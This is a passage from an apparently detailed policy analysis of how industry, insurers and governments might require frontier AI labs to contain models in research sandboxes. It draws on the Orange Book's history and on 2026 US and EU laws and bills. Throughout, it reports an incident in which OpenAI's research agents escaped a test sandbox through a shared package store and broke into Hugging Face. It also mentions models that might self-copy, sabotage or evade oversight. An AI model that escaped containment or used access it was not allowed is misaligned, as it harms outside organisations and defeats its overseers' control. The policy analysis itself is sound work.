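Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The calculation above supports him, since without a penalty, assessors have to catch cheating about twice as often before honesty becomes a company's better option. Bad publicity is a kind of penalty, particularly for a company about to sell shares, but nobody knows how large it would be. Assessors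 at two companies also reveal nothing about the others, and Anthropic's promise depends on every developer near the frontier.

### Industry standards

The companies already have an organisation for sharing safety work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes guidance on testing and managing severe risks. In 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This kind of cooperation is low-risk, and a confidential channel may let companies discuss weaknesses they wouldn't publish.

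It is hard to tell how well the channel works, because what passes through it is private. The events of 2026 aren't encouraging. Anthropic began to search its old test records only after OpenAI's public disclosure. The companies may have warned one another privately, but public disclosure is the only warning that visibly led anyone to act. OpenAI couldn't have shared the meaning of its early alerts through the Forum, though, because its own staff hadn't understood them.

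The Forum also doesn't police its members. A more useful standard would set requirements that an outsider could test, such as blocked connections, separate package stores and a deadline for pausing after an alarm. The practices that Anthropic sent to its outside testers in August would be a good first draft, because they set out what a tester should check before each run.

### Customers and insurers

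Large customers can demand precautions that nobody else can. Anthropic, for example, asked its outside testers to commit to such precautions. The testing company Irregular works for several frontier companies, so a demand from one of them could make tests safer for the others.

Businesses that buy AI agents have less influence over frontier companies' own research. They ask mainly about their own data, and suppliers have responded with settings that let administrators restrict an agent's connections or read its logs. There is little public evidence that they also ask how suppliers contain models still in training. The answer would be hard to verify, because most agent products have no published safety test results.

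The payment-card industry shows how customers and business partners can create demand for compartments. Card companies require shops that handle card numbers to meet a common security standard. Systems properly separated from the card data fall outside the assessment, so a shop that divides its network has much less to check and pay for, though the standard doesn't require the division. Buyers of AI agents could similarly offer suppliers shorter security reviews for agents that can access very little.

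Insurers have made such demands before. After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, many refused to sell cyber insurance to companies that didn't require a second proof of identity at login. Insurers had seen enough claims to know which precautions mattered. Claims involving AI agents are still rare, and many insurers have responded by trying to exclude AI risks. An exclusion may encourage caution, because the company has to pay for its own accidents, but it gives the insurer no reason to inspect the company's sandbox.

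Some specialist firms take the opposite approach. AIUC, for example, links insurance for agents to an audit against its own standard. This could work well for ordinary products but is much less suitable for frontier research, where a single failure could cause the kind of correlated losses that insurers already fear.

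## Getting governments to require containment

Customers and insurers have little influence over a frontier company's research environment, so any requirement to contain models there would probably have to come from a government. The US government tried something similar for ordinary computers in the 1980s. It graded commercial products for security and expected manufacturers to compete for the top grades, but hardly any did.

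### The Orange Book

The US military wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. At first it paid for research systems of its own, but in the late 1970s it switched to evaluating commercial products. It published its criteria in August 1983, and they became known as the Orange Book. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, lists the evaluations that followed, some of which covered successive versions of the same product:

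| Grade | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Users control who can open their files, and at C2 the system also records access | 33 |
| B1 | The system labels secret material and enforces the labels, whatever its users want | 28 |
| B2 and B3 | The design follows a formal security policy | 11 |
| A1 | A mathematical proof shows that the design follows the policy | 4 |

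Digital Equipment, then a leading computer manufacturer, aimed for A1. Its system ran several virtual machines on one VAX computer and kept them apart, as Karger, Zurko and colleagues explain in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*. Customers could still run Digital's ordinary operating systems inside them. Companies now use much the same kind of isolation for AI agents. Digital conceived the project in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984, began full tests with outside users in late 1989 and cancelled the project in 1990.

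#### Why Digital gave up

Slow evaluation, export rules and weak demand all contributed. Evaluation was slow partly because manufacturers couldn't be sure what the grades meant. An early draft of the grading criteria gave real products as examples of the grades, but the final version left them out. IBM's security software RACF had been one of the examples for C2, yet it received only a C1 in 1984. Evaluators also asked for design documents that manufacturers thought unnecessary at the lower grades. Blacker, a network-security system, spent five years in evaluation before it received the top grade, A1, in 1991.

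A quicker evaluation probably wouldn't have saved Digital's system, which took eight years just to reach full field tests. By then the computers it ran on were nearly obsolete. To save time, Digital had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting office computers. Many customers had moved from shared computers to individual workstations.

Export rules reduced the market further. The government was asking manufacturers to build very secure computers, but the State Department's controls on operating systems at the two highest grades would have interfered with many foreign sales, even to close NATO allies.

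Lipner, the manager who cancelled the project, says he did so because the market was too small. Other manufacturers' experience supports him. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of its first A1 system and never broke even. When it considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 grade would add at most 5% to the market for a B3 product. Government agencies would ask for strong security when inviting bids and then waive the requirement. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a later secure-computing project, also describes the government market as "far too small" to influence successful commercial manufacturers.

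Smith (1998), an outsider writing on a security mailing list, mainly blamed rising costs, the evaluation requirements and expected trouble with export approval, rather than weak demand. But those problems mattered so much because sales were low. A manufacturer with thousands of guaranteed buyers could have afforded a long evaluation and done without export sales.

The government did create demand at a lower grade. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Manufacturers completed 30 evaluations in the nine years to 1992 and 46 in the next six. Some of the increase came from repeat evaluations, but restricting what agencies could buy seems to have worked much better than publishing grades alone.

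#### Asking for the wrong thing

The Orange Book also required protections that few people wanted. Commercial customers were expected to value the compulsory labels that began at B1, but by 1990 it was clear that they didn't need the labels and wouldn't use them. An experiment at the Naval Research Laboratory found that the underlying security model was almost unusable for email between people with different clearances, a kind of work that networks were making common.

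Graded products also proved no safer than the rest when independent researchers began finding flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s. In 2014, the US successor to the scheme stopped evaluating whole operating systems because the security benefit didn't justify the cost, and kept only narrow tests of specific features. Lipner credits the Orange Book with making manufacturers take security more seriously, but concludes that it did more harm than good overall.

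### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the main US law on frontier AI companies. It requires the largest ones to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. These companies must also send California summaries of how they assessed the risks of internal use. But the law lets each company decide how strong its containment should be, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

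No US law sets a minimum standard for a research sandbox. SB 53 does impose documentation requirements on companies, so Booth's July 2026 statement that no law governed the security of internal deployments was slightly too strong.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require companies to report critical safety incidents. According to Booth, an incident counts only if it risks killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or destroying property worth over $1 billion, though California's law also covers a few narrower cases, such as a loss of control that injures somebody. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI was not legally required to disclose it.

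Mackenzie Arnold, director of US policy at the think tank LawAI, expects that under these thresholds "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version New York's legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. He said the governor signed a weaker version after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

A lower threshold wouldn't necessarily flood regulators with reports, even if it covered every case in which a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Anthropic's search of its records found only four serious incidents. OpenAI notified over 100 organisations, so it would have had more to report, but a regulator could manage that too.

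#### The European code

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. The code is closer to a containment rule than anything in US law. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to protect unreleased weights and restrict access to them. They also agree to guard against insiders, including models that might copy themselves or commit sabotage, and the code suggests sandboxes as one way to do this. They normally have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

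Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses, without changing that date.

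The Act mostly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so it is unclear how far it applies to purely internal research. Most of the agents in the July incident ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A regulator might argue that the Act applies because the same environment was also used for models meant for sale, but a rule written for research environments would make that argument unnecessary.

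### The US bills of 2026

Members of Congress had started on legislation before the July incident. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, which would pre-empt (override) state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In late June, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*.

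Two more bills followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran and Representative Ted Lieu want companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the main terms:

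- The bill covers a system that cost over $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers it to others, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.
- Companies must report incidents within 15 days.
- A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to $2 million a day, and ten times as much if it ignores an emergency order.

The larger penalty might well be enough to change a company's behaviour. In the earlier invented example, delaying a new model by two weeks cost a company about $250 million, whereas defying an order for two weeks would cost it $280 million in penalties.

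The bill's coverage is a bigger problem. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face incident in July. But the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. The July attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. The revenue condition could also exempt a new model during its first year on sale, if the law treated the model as a separate system.

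A shutdown order would have come too late in any case, because OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible only about a week after the attack. A kill switch can shorten an incident only once someone knows that a model needs to be stopped.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, prefers mandatory monitoring. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes his view that AI systems aren't yet at the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". The July agents did take control of outside computers, but OpenAI still had the means to stop them. Monitoring fits that incident better than the bill does, because the company didn't recognise the danger.

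#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their June draft into a separate bill, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The bill would require more of larger developers, and its requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors and create a post to oversee AI security, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

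Audits could do more for containment than a kill switch, because an auditor can inspect a research environment before anything goes wrong. Their effect would depend on whether auditors had to test the sandboxes or only read the company's policies.

The main dispute is over state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding new obligations on audits, incident reports and transparency about risk. Companies would then have one set of rules to follow, but California couldn't lower its reporting threshold if the federal one proved too high. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws where they are more protective, but no matching bill text had appeared by the end of November.

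#### Where the bills stand

None of these bills had become law by early December. In September, the Senate blocked another bill, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have made developers install a shutdown mechanism. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, but Lieu hopes to pass it before this Congress ends in early January. Any bill that doesn't pass by then has to start again in the next Congress.

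Its chances may improve. Giella notes that Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus. But before the election, President Trump threatened to veto anything Democrats passed if they won. AI is one of the few subjects the two parties might agree on.

### Tests and guidance without legal force

For now, the US federal government relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to show US authorities new models before release, but notes that these checks wouldn't stop a model that is still in testing. Senator Mark Warner proposed making such tests compulsory and putting the National Security Agency in charge. His proposal still wouldn't cover the months when a company trains a model and uses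 it internally, which is when the model has the fewest safeguards.

NIST, the US standards agency, has begun work on one of the gaps that companies can't close alone. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a paper for comment on how organisations could identify AI agents and control what each may do. A common method would let an online service recognise an agent and refuse requests outside its permissions, which Anthropic's servers could not do for Cowork. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, would direct NIST to write national standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and runs them, and revoking their access.

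The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies warns against giving agents broad access. Any company could start following it now, but there are no penalties for ignoring it, and it is meant for organisations that use agents rather than for companies that train them.

Guidance could still influence the market if governments applied it to their own purchases. An agency could refuse to buy an AI agent unless the supplier had tested its sandbox, much as agencies once had to buy computers that met the Orange Book's C2 security rating. That history suggests that agencies must not be able to waive the condition whenever a less secure product looks more convenient.

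### Rules and releases side by side

| Date in 2026 | AI companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| February | | NIST asks for comments on agent identity |
| 7 April | Anthropic gives about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview | |
| 4 June | | House members publish the Great American AI Act draft |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 | |
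| 12 June | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US bars foreigners from using either model |
| Late June | | Moran introduces the AI Incident Reporting Act |
| 30 June–1 July | Public access to Fable 5 resumes | The US lifts the restriction |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 21–23 July | OpenAI discloses its part | House members introduce the Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts |
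| By 5 August | Anthropic and Meta disclose similar incidents | The EU begins enforcing its rules for general-purpose models |
| September | OpenAI halts training for the second time | The Senate blocks Kennedy's bill, and six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| November | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2 | Trahan outlines changes to the FRONTIER Act |

Lieu and Moran had a bill ready two days after the disclosure, but more than four months later Congress had not passed it. In that time OpenAI had redesigned its research environment, found new flaws in it, stopped training and started again.

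The two rules that took effect on schedule, in California and the EU, were both written in 2025 or earlier, before anyone had seen an incident of this kind.

### The June restriction

The US government moved much faster against Anthropic, restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5's release. The White House directive applied to foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. The government didn't need a new law, because it already had power over exports.

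The order was a poor fit for the problem. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut the models down. An export rule sorts people by nationality, which is a weak predictor of whether someone would misuse a model. The order gave companies no reason to improve their safeguards or sandboxes, and it didn't address models inside the companies that built them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than two weeks after the government lifted the order.

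The order also took the models away from people using them for defence. Two days after it was issued, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to withdraw it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They argued that security teams needed the models to find and repair flaws, and that no real risk justified the ban. The executives had an interest in getting their tools back, but their complaint about defenders was reasonable. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that such a blunt restriction could slow repairs and divide teams that include foreign staff.

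In the longer term, companies may cooperate less. One lawyer told Bloomberg Government that a company has little reason to volunteer its next model for testing if it thinks the government's tests are inaccurate and sees them lead to harsh action. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy nonprofit, expected companies to spend their time competing for political favour. A published standard would reduce both problems, because companies could see in advance what they had to do.

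The order had the advantage of being as quick to reverse as to impose, and it lasted only 18 days. If Congress had written the same restriction into a statute, removing it would have taken another vote.

### How long to wait

The June order is a good argument for taking time. Few legislators know how a package store can connect two sandboxes, and consultation brings in people who do. It also lets small companies object to rules that only large ones could afford. Most importantly, it reduces the risk of writing the wrong design into law. A legislature that acted early might easily have adopted a strict-sounding rule that a person must approve every risky action by an agent. Claude Code's users approve nearly all such requests, and companies would have had to keep the prompts long after they stopped protecting anyone.

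Consultation doesn't guarantee a good rule. The Orange Book took about four years of drafting and repeated meetings with manufacturers, and it still misjudged what customers would use. A trial with real users might have been more informative than another draft.

Much of the delay in Congress comes from other business and a lack of urgency rather than consultation, so it doesn't improve the bills. In September, Senator Rick Scott listed the budget and other unfinished work and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found it unusual that the bills were stuck even though the heads of leading AI companies were asking for regulation.

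A rough calculation helps to compare a quick, crude rule with a slow, careful one. Suppose AI accidents cost outsiders $100 million a month. A crude rule would prevent half of that from today. A careful rule would prevent 80% but take another 12 months to write. After *T* months, the two have prevented the same amount of damage when:

**50 × T = 80 × (T − 12)**

This gives *T* = 32, so the careful rule is better only if it stays suitable for at least 20 months after it takes effect. AI agents have changed a great deal in less time than that. The case for acting early is even stronger if a single accident in the first year could be catastrophic.

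A government could use both rules, imposing the crude one now with an expiry date and replacing it when the careful one is ready. In the example, that would prevent $600 million of damage during the year of drafting. The example leaves out the cost of complying with two different rules, so the temporary one should require measures that companies are likely to need anyway. Some temporary rules outlive their purpose, so the expiry should be automatic.

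### Outcomes, designs or liability

A containment law could specify a result, specify how companies must build their systems, or make them pay for the damage they cause. The July incident gives a rough test of each:

| Kind of rule | Example | How it would have applied in July |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High-risk code must run in a virtual machine | Little help, because the agents left through a shared service |
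| Outcome | High-risk jobs must not be able to reach the internet, even indirectly | OpenAI's environment would have failed a thorough check |
| Liability | The developer pays for damage to others | OpenAI would have owed Hugging Face its losses, after the attack |

Compliance with design rules is easy to check. An auditor can see in an afternoon whether a company uses virtual machines. But a company can comply and still leave a security gap that the rule doesn't cover, and the rule may prevent it from adopting a better design. The Orange Book's labeling requirement had both problems.

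Old, general designs are the safest to put into law. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing access by default in 1975, and the advice still holds despite the changes in computing since then. A law could reasonably require research sandboxes to block outgoing connections unless someone permits them, and to prevent separate jobs from writing to the same store. OpenAI or Anthropic adopted each of these protections after incidents of its own.

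Outcome rules leave engineers free to choose the method, so they should last longer than rules that prescribe one, but compliance is hard to prove. If the limit were one escape in a million runs, a company would need about three million clean runs to show that it complied, and would have to start again with each new model. A workable outcome rule has to specify something an inspector can check directly, such as whether every connection on a forbidden list fails. The Orange Book's successors similarly ended up with narrow tests of particular features.

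A company might prepare only for the test, blocking every connection on the inspector's list and overlooking one that isn't on it. Inspectors could change the list without notice and let a capable model search for other routes, as Anthropic asks its outside testers to do. This would cost more than using a checklist and require inspectors who know as much as the company's own engineers, and such people are scarce.

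Liability needs no inspectors, and it raises the loss from an accident that a company considers when deciding how much to spend on containment. It also covers mistakes that no regulator has thought of. But somebody must be able to trace the damage to the company. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked, but neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic contacted had noticed anything. Fines or damages also can't make up for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

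Liability therefore suits smaller accidents, such as a deleted database or a stolen credential, because the victim can usually say what it lost and the developer can afford to pay. If an accident could kill people or cause more damage than the company could pay for, a government has to inspect the environment the AI system runs in beforehand. In both cases the government needs reports of small failures, because Anthropic found its own first incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one.
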